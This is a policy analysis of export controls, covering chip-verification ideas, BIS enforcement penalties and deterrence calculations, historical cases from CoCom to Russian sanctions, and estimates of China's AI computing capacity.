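Hidden chips are harder to find than nuclear material, which gives off radiation and can leave traces that inspectors can collect when it is processed. An unplugged chip looks like any other electronics. A large data centre in use consumes a lot of power and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect, but Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Any register of chips would start with gaps, because hundreds of thousands have probably already reached China illegally.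 Checking only declared chips would repeat the IAEA's early mistake in Iraq, where regular inspections of declared sites missed a secret weapons programme.

It is also harder to decide how many missing chips would matter than how much missing uranium would. About 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium is enough for a bomb, and that amount changes little from year to year. But the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability falls as developers find more efficient methods, so a loss that inspectors could ignore today might be serious in three years.

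A chip's location is also little evidence of how it is being used. A chip in its declared rack can be training a forbidden model for a customer on another continent, whereas uranium that stays in a sealed store is not being made into a bomb. Inspectors would therefore also have to check what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres keep records of what their chips do, and that inspectors rerun a sample of the work to check the records. The reruns would require a computing centre that both sides trusted with their secrets.

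Another proposal is to let groups of chips, perhaps 128 at a time, communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. Each group could still answer users' questions, since sending text takes little bandwidth, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the building to install and monitor the limits, but not to the code running on the chips.

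## Penalties, seizures and deterrence

When a chip fails a location check or an end-user certificate turns out to be forged, officials often have to decide how to respond before they know who arranged the deal.

### Choosing a response

Suppose BIS agents hear that 40 servers in a Los Angeles warehouse, licensed for export to Malaysia, are probably going to China. They can hold the servers, or let them leave and see who collects them. Later they can warn or fine the companies involved, put the buyer on the Entity List, or ask the Justice Department to prosecute.

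| Response | What officials need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | Signs of a possible violation | Costs the exporter nothing |
| Holding or seizing goods | Grounds to suspect an illegal export, and stronger proof to keep them | Alerts the network |
| Watching | A lead worth following | The goods may be lost |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | The buyer can use a new company |
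| Fine | A violation that is more likely than not | Hard to collect abroad |
| Prosecution | Proof of wilful conduct beyond reasonable doubt | Slow, and needs the defendant in custody |

BIS's penalty guidance, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, reserves warning letters mainly for minor violations by companies that tried to comply, and for doubtful cases that don't justify a fine. In somewhat more serious cases, BIS can suspend a denial order, which would take away a company's right to export, on condition that the company trains its staff and improves its checks. These measures may be enough for an exporter that misread a rule, but they wouldn't deter a front company that planned the diversion from the start.

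Seizing the servers stops the harm immediately and requires less proof than punishing anyone. If the government then wins the right to keep them, whoever paid for them loses the money. But the seizure also alerts the network that officials know about it. Once goods are abroad, American officers need another government's help, as they needed help from Germany and Italy to intercept the ship BBC China.

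Monitoring a suspect shipment instead of seizing it can reveal the real customer and other suppliers. This is most justified when the goods are easy to replace, because a single seizure then achieves little. It is hardest to justify for goods such as centrifuge rotors, where one delivery could matter a great deal. Investigators can reduce the risk by tracking the shipment or replacing its contents with something harmless.

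BIS can add an entity to the Entity List without a trial or proof that anyone broke the law. In March 2025 it listed 27 Chinese entities for acquiring "or attempting to acquire" American goods to support China's military modernisation. A listing works abroad because it binds those who sell to the listed entity.

BIS can usually fine a company without showing that it knew it was breaking the rules. Prosecutors do have to show this, but they can seek up to 20 years in prison for each violation. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) points out that Chinese firms operating in the United States can legally buy advanced chips there. Prosecutors therefore have to prove an illegal export or a plan for one.

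### People and companies abroad

American export law still applies to goods after they leave the country, so it also covers foreign resellers. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, BIS can impose a civil penalty on such a company on its own authority, but an arrest requires an indictment and extradition. The United States has no extradition treaty with China. Li Fangwei has avoided arrest for over a decade, and two defendants in the Super Micro case are fugitives. An indictment still exposes a fugitive to arrest when travelling.

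A fine is effective against a foreign company that has assets or business to lose in the United States. Bosch has large American operations, so it had good reason to settle. A trader in Hong Kong with a rented office can ignore the fine. BIS can then forbid others to supply the trader with American goods, but its owner can register another company.

Evidence is also getting harder to obtain. The trade lawyer Fisher-Owens told Kharon (2026) that exporters could until recently require Chinese distributors to disclose their customers' full names. Beijing has since told Chinese businesses to ignore certain American sanctions. Fisher-Owens expects that such information will be harder to get, but that some distributors will keep cooperating to please their suppliers.

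### Three settlements

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was $374,474 in August 2026, according to the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, so twice the value is the higher figure for any transaction above about $187,000.

The table compares the three large settlements of 2025 and 2026, using figures from BIS.

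| Company | Value of goods | BIS penalty | Penalty as a multiple of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence (July 2025) | $45.3 million | $95 million | 2.1 |
| Applied Materials (February 2026) | $126 million | $252 million | 2.0 |
| Bosch (June 2026) | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 0.5 |

Applied Materials paid the maximum penalty, although BIS accepted that its compliance staff had misunderstood the law. According to Kharon, the company had worried that waiting for a licence could put $1 billion of business a year at risk. Fisher-Owens sees the penalty as a sign that BIS will seek the full amount when a company has no real mitigating factors, because the agency thinks large companies take little notice of small fines. Applied Materials must also audit its compliance programme several times, and the compliance staff and executives responsible no longer work there.

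Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred technology to listed parties. The company froze sales to the alias of the National University of Defense Technology, then agreed to move the contracts to Phytium, a company linked to the same university. The sales to the alias were worth $45.3 million. The penalty was slightly more than twice that amount, probably because it also covers the transfers to Phytium. In addition to the penalty, Cadence forfeited about $45 million to the Justice Department.

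Bosch reported its own violations. The penalty guidance sets a starting point for settlements that depends on disclosure and on whether the case is "egregious":

| | Company disclosed it | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to half the value | Up to the full value |
| Egregious case | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

Bosch's penalty is exactly half the value of its sales, which fits a non-egregious case that the company disclosed. If BIS had judged the case egregious and Bosch had not disclosed it, the maximum would have been about $145 million, four times the actual penalty. Disclosure and the seriousness of the case each account for a factor of two in that difference. BIS suspended about $3.6 million of the penalty to reflect profits that Bosch gave up to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute.

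Even so, a company that discovers a violation may be tempted to keep quiet. Suppose the illegal sales were worth $10 million and the case is not egregious. The penalty is up to $5 million if the company discloses the violation, and up to $10 million if it stays silent and officials find out. If BIS charges the full amount each time, silence is cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%. But BIS treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, so silence could make the case egregious. That would raise the maximum penalty to $20 million and lower the break-even chance to 25%. Many disclosed cases end with a warning letter or no action, which makes disclosure more attractive than these figures suggest.

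### When a penalty deters

A smuggler faces a similar calculation. Take an invented dealer who buys servers for $100 million and resells them in China for $150 million. If officials catch the dealer, it gives up the $50 million profit and pays a penalty of twice the purchase price, or $200 million. With a chance of punishment p, the deal breaks even when:

(1 − p) × $50 million = p × $200 million

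p = 50 ÷ 250 = 20%

The deal therefore loses money on average only if the chance of punishment exceeds 20%. Other assumptions change the result considerably:

| What happens if officials catch the dealer | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| They seize the servers before resale and collect the penalty | 14% |
| It gives up the profit and pays the penalty at once | 20% |
| It gives up the profit and pays the penalty five years later | 32% |
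| They seize the servers from a front company that cannot pay the penalty | 33% |
| They find a front company after resale, with no assets left | None |

The third row assumes that the dealer can earn 10% a year on the money until it pays, so $250 million due in five years costs it only about $155 million today. Such delays are normal. Applied Materials made its illegal shipments in 2021 and 2022 and settled in 2026, and Cadence settled almost ten years after its violations began. A dealer can also repeat the deal while officials investigate. If it completes five deals and officials can prove only one, its total profit of $250 million equals its punishment, so it breaks even if punishment is certain and profits on average if it isn't.

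In the last row, a larger fine would make no difference because the owners have already taken the profit out of the company. Seizing the goods would still hurt the network, which has paid for them. Imprisoning the owners would too, if officials can arrest them. Officials can also pursue the manufacturer or distributor that supplied the front company, since the supplier has assets and a business to protect, but generally only if the supplier knew of the diversion or ignored red flags.

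Deterrence depends on the chance of punishment, which is lower than the chance of detection. Even if investigators detect a quarter of chip smuggling, as one estimate assumes, and punish half the dealers they detect, the chance of punishment is only 12.5%. The hypothetical deal would then earn almost $19 million on average. Smugglers may not calculate this carefully, and many people would refuse a profitable deal that carried a small risk of prison. Still, because a front company's owners will never pay the fine, doubling the chance of punishment would deter them more than doubling the fine would.

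### BIS's budget and staff

Raising that chance requires investigators. BIS had 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 585 in fiscal 2024, according to GAO, and its funding roughly doubled over the same period. Part of the new money went to enforcing the controls on Russia after 2022.

In fiscal 2026 Congress gave BIS $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee. About $122 million of that is for enforcement, which has 299 positions, including 25 officials stationed abroad. Kessler (2026) told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that these officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $301 million for enforcement, with 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. Its request for the whole bureau was $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

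Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) puts the cost of 290 agents and 23 support specialists at nearly $152 million, or about $490,000 each. Kessler said that BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Divided among today's 299 enforcement positions, that is about $54,000 each in 2024 and $1.1 million in 2025, so fines per position exceeded the cost of a new one only in 2025. Most of the money comes from a few large settlements, whose timing depends on when long investigations finish. Revenue is also a poor measure of enforcement because deterring violations would eventually reduce fines.

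In May, the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 for a bill that provides the full $450 million for BIS (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill text on 12 November, and the accompanying summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $414.2 million for BIS. Neither bill is law. A stopgap measure funds the government until 11 December, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes a senator who expects another to last until February or March. Stopgaps normally continue existing spending levels, so BIS may have to wait well into 2027 for money to hire the new agents.

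### Paying informants and accrediting auditors

Insiders often know things investigators would take years to discover. A warehouse worker who watches colleagues stick serial numbers on dummy servers has better evidence than any trade database. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. For a penalty as large as Applied Materials', the reward would be $25 million to $76 million.

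Rewards would also push companies to disclose violations quickly, because a company generally gets no credit for reporting what the government already knows. But employees might go straight to BIS without giving their employer a chance to correct an honest mistake, and the short-staffed bureau would have to sort through many weak tips. If the reward were a share of the fine, someone who exposed a front company without assets would earn nothing. A fixed minimum reward could solve that problem, but it would do less for an informant in China, who might be punished there.

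BIS could also use the accredited private auditors that Avellar and Grunewald propose. Making an audit a condition of export would allow many more checks without a large increase in government staff. But an auditor chosen and paid by the exporter has a reason not to find problems. BIS could assign the auditors itself and withdraw accreditation from careless ones, but it would then need staff to check their work. Auditors would also need access to confidential shipping data, and they could not force a foreign reseller to show them its records. Government agents would therefore still have to investigate any leads from an audit.

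### Enforcement during trade talks

BIS neither added nor removed any companies on the Entity List in the first half of 2026, which the law firm Miller & Chevalier calls unusually quiet. The trade truce with China is a likely reason, though the firm also mentions high staff turnover and a long government shutdown, which slowed the bureau's work in general.

The suspension of the 50% rule on companies owned by listed firms is more clearly linked to trade. Squire Patton Boggs (2025) describes it as part of an exchange in which China agreed to suspend the worldwide application of its October 2025 controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic and military products need. That concession was valuable to the United States, but for the first six months of 2026 neither the rule nor a new listing covered the subsidiaries that listed firms set up.

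Fines and prosecutions continued during the truce, including the Applied Materials settlement and the Super Micro case. Listings may be easier to trade away because they are policy decisions that officials can delay without explanation, whereas an indictment puts a criminal case before a judge. Prosecutors can still drop charges. CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), an opinion article published before President Trump's trip to Beijing, urged the administration not to offer to drop charges in return for trade concessions, but cited no case in which it had done so.

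## How well controls worked before AI chips

Fines and indictments show how active enforcers are, but not whether controls weakened any weapons programme. To judge that, researchers have to compare what a programme achieved with what it would have achieved without controls. Controls can delay a programme, raise its costs, or reduce the quality or quantity of the goods it obtains.

In a hypothetical case, a missile factory imported 10,000 chips a year at $10 each before controls began, and smugglers now bring it 6,000 a year at $30 each. The factory gets 40% fewer chips, but the controls can look like a failure because investigators find the chips in wreckage and the factory's spending on them has risen from $100,000 to $180,000. The factory may still make as many missiles as before if it has stocks or can take chips from civilian products.

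Export controls do not account for every delay in a weapons programme. Nuclear weapons programmes that began after 1970 took more than twice as long on average as earlier ones, and the political scientist Jacques Hymans attributes this mainly to leaders who interfered with their scientists. A programme may also slow because the state runs out of money or loses interest.

The best evidence would compare a controlled buyer with a similar buyer who faced no controls, but almost no such comparisons exist for the Cold War. After a National Academies panel spent more than two years on the question, its chairman wrote in *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) that reliable data on the effectiveness of controls were still "very difficult to obtain".

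### CoCom and the Soviet lag in computing

CoCom tried to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc for 45 years. Much of the evidence on its results comes from a KGB officer code-named Farewell, who gave Soviet documents on the collection of foreign technology to the West in 1981. The US Department of Defense published many of the details in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The study names no author, but the CIA probably wrote it. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told a correspondent that "you may find the graphics and style familiar", according to the declassified *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*.

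In the early 1980s Soviet defence ministries made more than 3,500 requests a year for particular Western equipment or documents, and collectors met about a third of them. This is weak evidence that export controls, counterintelligence and company security had some effect, although the study took it as a strong sign. The collectors may have failed for other reasons, and ministries that expected success probably asked for more. Unmet requests also stayed on the list, so the share met in one year understates what the Soviets eventually got. Over the whole 1976–80 plan, they counted half of their requests as fully met.

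A separate Soviet programme bought production equipment in bulk through front companies and smugglers. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s it obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment, including machines that grow silicon crystals and machines that test finished circuits. The Department of Defense attributed Soviet progress in microelectronics largely to this equipment. The Western lead in the field had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years.

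These purchases show that CoCom's controls had serious gaps. They also suggest that the controls mattered, because if Western machines helped the Soviets catch up, the lack of those machines had been holding them back.

The academies' panel was less alarmed. In *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of its 1987 report, it put the Soviet Union 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and saw no sign that the gap was closing. A year later the Pentagon warned that the Soviets were rapidly closing the gap in the quality of military hardware, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*. They could both be right, because the Soviet Union put its best technology into weapons, while Western weapons often used older technology than Western shops were selling. The Pentagon also had a reason to stress the danger, since it was trying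 to save strict controls from opponents in Congress and industry.

A second panel found in 1991 that the lag was still at least 5 to 10 years in most key technologies. The National Academies printed Defense Department tables showing the United States ahead in 13 of 20 military technologies in 1986 and in 15 of 20 in 1990. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because one of the two gains was in power sources, a field that the Pentagon had narrowed to pulsed power in the later table. The Soviets had also moved ahead in two fields, conventional warheads and armour.

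The persistent Soviet lag does not show how much CoCom contributed to it. The CIA's *Prospects for Soviet Military Technology and Research and Development* estimated that Soviet military technology was weakest in microelectronics, computers and automation, all of which CoCom restricted. But new products also quickly replaced old ones in these fields, and the Soviet system was bad at introducing new products. Factory managers who stopped production to install a new process risked missing their quotas, and secrecy kept research institutes from learning of each other's work.

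Copying Western technology did not let the Soviets catch up. They based their Ryad computers on IBM's and copied an Intel microprocessor so closely that they kept part of its number. But a copy appears years after the original, and engineers cannot learn the skills needed to produce a dense chip in quantity by examining it. The 1987 panel thought reliance on outdated Western designs might even have widened the Soviet lag. It concluded that losing a few units of most products to the Soviets would do little harm, but losing a few machines that make other products could do great harm.

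The panel also judged that espionage gave the Soviets more than diversion did. The Soviets estimated that stolen documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years of development. Export controls are not designed to stop spies, so such losses do not show that the controls failed.

CoCom probably prolonged the Soviet lag in making chips and computers, but nobody has shown by how many years. The Soviet Union would very likely have lagged without it.

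### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

The most famous breach of CoCom's rules involved machine tools. In 1979 a Soviet trade agency asked a small Japanese trading company to find a supplier of large milling machines. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group, agreed to sell four for about $17 million, and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk agreed to supply their electronic controls for about $2 million.

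The machines that Toshiba Machine sold to the Soviet Union were two storeys high and could cut ship propellers up to 11 metres across. They could control movement along nine axes at once, which let them cut complex curves. CoCom allowed exports of machines that controlled only two. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a two-axis model, and said it would be used for "improving the electric power utility" in Leningrad, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard in 1983 and 1984.

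Neither country's customs service noticed. CoCom learned of the sale in December 1985, when Hitori Kumagai, the trading company's former representative in Moscow, wrote to it after losing his job. Kumagai had allegedly first asked Toshiba to pay for his silence, according to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies.

The court's punishment was mild. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine about $15,700 and gave two executives suspended sentences. The convictions covered only later shipments of parts and software because the time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had run out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. American politicians, already angry about the trade deficit with Japan, smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer in front of reporters.

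They were angry because navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. A propeller makes noise as its blades pass through the uneven water behind the hull, and small flaws in the blades add to the noise. A computer-controlled machine can cut the designed shape precisely and repeatedly. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (September 1987) pointed out that a navy can fit new propellers to its existing submarines, whereas most other ways of silencing them require a new design. One or two machines could therefore help make a whole fleet quieter.

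Some American politicians claimed the machines alone had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its earlier level. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, the Pentagon said undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion. That was about 50 times what the Soviets had paid. The academies' 1991 panel, which saw classified evidence, also concluded that the new propellers had substantially reduced America's ability to track Soviet ships and submarines.

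Wicken, who worked from public sources, gives several reasons to doubt that the sale had so large an effect:

- Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the Victor III class, which came into service before the machines arrived.
- In nuclear submarines most of the noise comes from the machinery and not the propeller.
- Norwegian and probably American experts thought that the Soviets already knew how to design a quiet propeller and could finish one by hand. American yards still did much of this work by hand themselves.

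American officials gave conflicting accounts even of whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale. Toshiba's lawyers reported that its employees had seen French milling machines in the Soviet Union in 1983. A government source replied that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*.

These accounts are easier to reconcile if the machines saved time. Finishing propellers by hand is slow, and the Soviet navy had about 300 submarines. The Norwegian government and the director of Norway's defence research institute thought the machines mattered mainly because they let the Soviets make many more good propellers. Without the sale, the Soviet Union would probably still have had quiet submarines, but quietening the rest of the fleet would have taken longer.

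### Kemp's argument about centrifuges

Controls on nuclear equipment have a simpler aim, because a government cannot build a bomb without weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls making this material the hardest step. For decades officials assumed that a developing country could not build centrifuges without foreign designs, parts and materials.

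R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former adviser to the State Department, studied the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that governments could effectively control.

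Kemp argues that the technology needed for a first bomb has hardly changed, while ordinary industry has improved everywhere. A workshop that could not make a good rotor in 1960 may have the machine tools to do so now. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp found 14 countries had built centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", and that access to technology had stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. MIT News' *3 Questions* reports that he also concluded today's policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes.

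If Kemp is right, controls mainly affect states that choose to buy abroad. A determined government could avoid the supplier regimes altogether, leaving investigators fewer purchases to find. Kemp therefore wants governments to work more on the reasons states want nuclear weapons. LobeLog's sympathetic review, *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, describes this as a rebalancing, so Kemp does not necessarily want to abolish controls.

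Many of the countries with centrifuge programmes, such as the Netherlands, Japan and Australia, already had strong industries, so their success does not show that a poor country could do the same. A state with weaker industry that wanted a bomb and faced export controls is a harder test.

| Programme | What it bought abroad | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, from the mid-1970s | Parts, materials and machine tools | Weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s |
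| Iraq, from 1987 | German designs, parts and expertise | A few test machines by the 1991 war |
| Libya, first deliveries in 1997 | Nearly everything | No working group of centrifuges by the end of 2003 |
| Iran, from 1987 | Designs and parts, before making its own | Enrichment on a small scale in 2006 |

All four bought from foreign suppliers, but this does not refute Kemp, because it does not prove that they had to. Buying was the quickest route while European firms were willing to sell, and many of the parts that Pakistan ordered in the 1970s were not on any control list. Refuting Kemp would require an example of a state that controls had cut off from foreign supplies and that then tried seriously to build centrifuges and failed.

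Iraq comes closest, although it used a different method. In the 1980s it put most of its effort into separating uranium with large electromagnets, which the United States had done during the Second World War and then largely abandoned as inefficient. Much of the equipment was too ordinary to control, and Iraq made a lot of it at home. Inspectors later found a huge programme that foreign governments had missed, which supports Kemp, since Iraq had needed suppliers less than officials thought. The case also supports his critics, because the method Iraq could pursue alone was slow and had produced only small amounts of low-enriched uranium after years of work.

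Libya's failure is harder to interpret. Libya had money, good designs and the services of Khan's network, yet it never got a group of centrifuges working. Controls deserve some credit, because rotors were the hardest parts to obtain and none had arrived for the 10,000 P2 centrifuges Libya had ordered. But Libya also lacked engineers. Kemp could fairly argue that a government that orders a finished plant never learns to build one, and that Libya might have done better with a small team of its own.

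Defenders of controls reply that delay is valuable even if a state eventually succeeds. Iran began enriching uranium about 19 years after its first purchase. Its early centrifuges often broke, and it had trouble getting enough maraging steel and high-quality carbon fibre for better ones. Workmanship matters because a plant needs thousands of centrifuges running at once. If 20% of a plant's 5,000 centrifuges break each year, the workshops must make 1,000 good ones a year just to replace them. Kemp's history is mostly about building one working centrifuge, and a state that can do that may not be able to make them reliably in such numbers.

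Controls do not account for all 19 years. Iran suspended enrichment for a time during talks with European governments, and its own priorities changed. Later, sabotage destroyed many of its machines. Still, delay can prevent a country from getting a bomb if politics changes in the meantime. War ended Iraq's programme before the country had a bomb, and Libya gave up its programme.

States can probably build basic centrifuges without suppliers, as Kemp argues, but controls still slow their programs and make the centrifuges less reliable. Controls also help with detection, because a state that prefers to buy must use the kind of network that exposed Libya. They would not help much against a patient state with good engineers that bought nothing.

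### Condor II and the missiles of Iran and North Korea

In the 1980s Argentina began developing the Condor II, a missile meant to carry about 500 kilograms roughly 1,000 kilometres. Egypt joined the project, and Iraq helped pay for it. Argentina had some rocket engineers but depended on European companies for guidance, solid-fuel technology and much of the design.

The Condor II project was one reason the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Several of the project's suppliers were in those countries, so governments could put pressure on them. In June 1988 American agents arrested Abdelkader Helmy, a rocket engineer in California who was trying to send Egypt heat-resistant carbon materials for missiles. Egypt soon withdrew from the project. Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, cancelled it in the early 1990s, and Argentina later handed over missile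 parts for destruction and joined the regime.

Condor II is probably the regime's clearest success, but the project had other problems at the same time. Argentina was in a severe economic crisis, and Menem wanted better relations with Washington. Iraq, the project's main funder, invaded Kuwait in 1990 and came under a UN embargo. Controls made the project more expensive to continue just when Argentina had the least money and the most to gain from stopping.

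North Korea had no such reasons to stop. It obtained Soviet Scud missiles from Egypt, worked out how to make them, and tested its own version in 1984, three years before the regime began. The Scud burns liquid fuel and uses 1950s technology, so North Korea could build it without many of the advanced materials that Condor II needed. It then made larger missiles and sold them to Iran and Pakistan. The regime could not stop these sales because North Korea was not a member. In 2017 it tested missiles that could probably reach the continental United States.

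Iran based its early missiles on North Korean ones and then moved to solid fuel, which makes a missile quicker to launch but harder to produce. Both countries still buy foreign materials and electronics, but each now has engineers with decades of experience, and losing one supplier is unlikely to stop either programme.

The timing of controls seems to have mattered a great deal. They hurt the Condor II missile program while it still depended on a few European firms, but by the time the control regime was working, North Korea already had a missile it could make and sell.

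### Russia since 2022

The controls on Russia are the best documented, because customs records show what Russia bought and the wreckage of its weapons shows what it used. The controls also began suddenly, which makes it easier to compare trade before and after.

Other countries replaced a large part of the European trade that Russia lost. In the customs figures that Chupilkin and colleagues compiled, the extra goods sent to Russia from China and Turkey, and those sent to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, totaled $42.8 billion. If all of them reached Russia, they replaced 66% of the lost EU and British exports. The true share is probably lower, because some of the goods stayed where they were sent. But these figures cover all goods, and the share may have been higher for weapon parts, which Russia had more reason to replace than luxury goods.

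The KSE Institute, an economics research centre in Kyiv, has examined Russia's imports of what it calls battlefield goods, the goods that matter most to the country's weapons industry. These imports fell sharply in the spring of 2022, then recovered as traders found new routes. In the first ten months of 2023, their value was only about 10% below its level before the full-scale invasion. Most of the goods came through China and Hong Kong, and many carried Western brand names.

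This recovery looks less complete after accounting for prices. In 2025 economists at the Bank of Finland found that prices of controlled goods China sold to Russia rose by about 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with about 9% for the same kinds of goods sold elsewhere. The two studies cover different goods and periods, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. If spending fell by 10% while prices rose by 87%, the quantity fell to 48% of its earlier level (0.90 ÷ 1.87).

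That probably overstates the fall. Customs data record the average value of a shipment, so the price also appears to rise when Russia buys better models or goods it used to get from Europe. Some importers may also overstate prices to move money out of the country. Still, the comparison with other buyers suggests that Russia pays a real premium, and that studies that look only at the value of trade understate the effect of the controls.

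Export controls did not stop Russia from expanding weapons production. Ukrainian and Western estimates put its output of Kh-101 cruise missiles at around 50 in 2021 and more than 400 in 2023. The controls may still have had some effect, because Russia also greatly increased military spending and put factories on longer shifts. With free access to parts, it might have built more missiles or built them more cheaply.

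Restricting chips is a poor way to limit the number of missiles because each missile needs so few of them. If each missile contains 200 foreign chips, a factory making 400 missiles a year needs 80,000 chips, which would fit in a van. Raising the price of chips also has little effect. If the chips in a missile cost $10,000 and the missile costs $1 million, doubling the price of the chips adds 1% to the cost of the missile.

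Shortages also affect low-priority buyers first. In 2022 Russia's largest carmaker sold new cars without airbags or anti-lock brakes because it lacked parts. Missile factories could take chips from civilian stocks and outbid other buyers. Controls on machine tools may do more in the long run, because tools wear out and a factory cannot replace a large one with parts small enough to smuggle in a suitcase. Their effect would appear slowly, as worse quality or a limit on further growth.

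Substitution has also been uneven. Russian parts replaced many foreign ones in the Kh-69 missile that Conflict Armament Research examined, but not in the Shahed-type drones. Investigators cannot always tell whether a domestic part works as well as the foreign one. Controls have made the missile worse if its domestic parts are inferior, but otherwise they have made Russia less dependent on the West. The missile's failure rate would be better evidence of a decline in quality than the origin of its chips.

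### What controls cost the seller

The estimate that American controls cost exporters $9.3 billion in 1985 comes from William Finan, an economic consultant who worked for the 1987 panel. Finan, in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, divides it as follows:

| Cost | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Lost sales to other Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost sales to the Soviet bloc and China | 1.4 |
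| Paperwork and other administration | 0.5 |
| Reduced research spending | 0.5 |
| Licences refused | 0.5 |
| Lost profits | 0.5 |

Nearly two thirds of the total losses came from lost sales to countries the controls did not target. Western customers avoided American suppliers because licensing was slow and because the United States restricted resale. The losses were greatest for less advanced goods, which customers could easily buy elsewhere and which mattered least to security.

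Finan thought his estimate was low because it left out long-term damage to American firms' reputation. But lost sales can exceed lost income, because workers and factories can make something else. The Congressional Research Service later estimated the annual loss to the US economy at $500 million to $14 billion, and described the effects on long-run growth as far more uncertain.

Satellites show why such estimates vary so much. In the 1990s American companies used cheap Chinese rockets to launch commercial satellites. In 1996 a rocket failed and destroyed an American-built satellite. Engineers from the companies helped investigate, and critics said their advice could also improve Chinese missiles. Congress then moved commercial satellites from the dual-use list to the weapons list. From March 1999 companies needed an arms export licence from the State Department to sell satellites and many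 ordinary parts, even to close allies.

A European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites without any controlled American parts, which customers could launch from China without US government approval. American companies said they were losing the market. According to one widely quoted comparison, their share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. Other industry figures showed a smaller fall, from about two thirds of revenue to about 40%.

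The size of the fall depends on the measure and the period. Companies order only a few dozen large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a handful of contracts can change market shares considerably. Orders and revenue also move at different times, and figures that include satellites for the US government give a higher American share. None of these comparisons shows what would have happened without the rule, because European firms had been improving before 1999 and the collapse of the telecommunications boom in 2001 hurt every manufacturer.

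Estimates of lost sales differ just as widely. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, put the loss at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. In an earlier US government survey, space companies said the rules cost them about $600 million a year in sales between 2003 and 2006. The two figures cover different periods and may not count the same products. The higher one is also based on the assumption that American companies would have kept much of their old market share without the rules.

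The security benefit is also hard to measure. The rule largely ended Chinese launches of American satellites and kept American engineers away from Chinese rockets. But China's rockets became reliable, and its satellite industry grew. In 2012 the Defense and State departments concluded that most commercial communications satellites could safely come off the weapons list. Congress allowed the change, which took effect in November 2014, but kept the ban on exports to China.

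## What the chip controls have done to China's AI

Four years after the first US controls on AI chips, China has far less computing capacity than the United States. Its leading chip designer, Huawei, makes slower chips than Nvidia and fewer of them. But China's best AI models trail American ones by only months, and its military still buys Nvidia chips. It is hard to say how much of the gap the controls caused, because China would have lagged in some areas anyway.

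### Computing capacity

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks make up about a third of China's total. Including them would raise the share to about 8%.

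Neither estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A South China Morning Post report, relayed by the Russian trade site ServerNews in October 2026, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came out before the November rule on remote access, which could prevent much of that growth.

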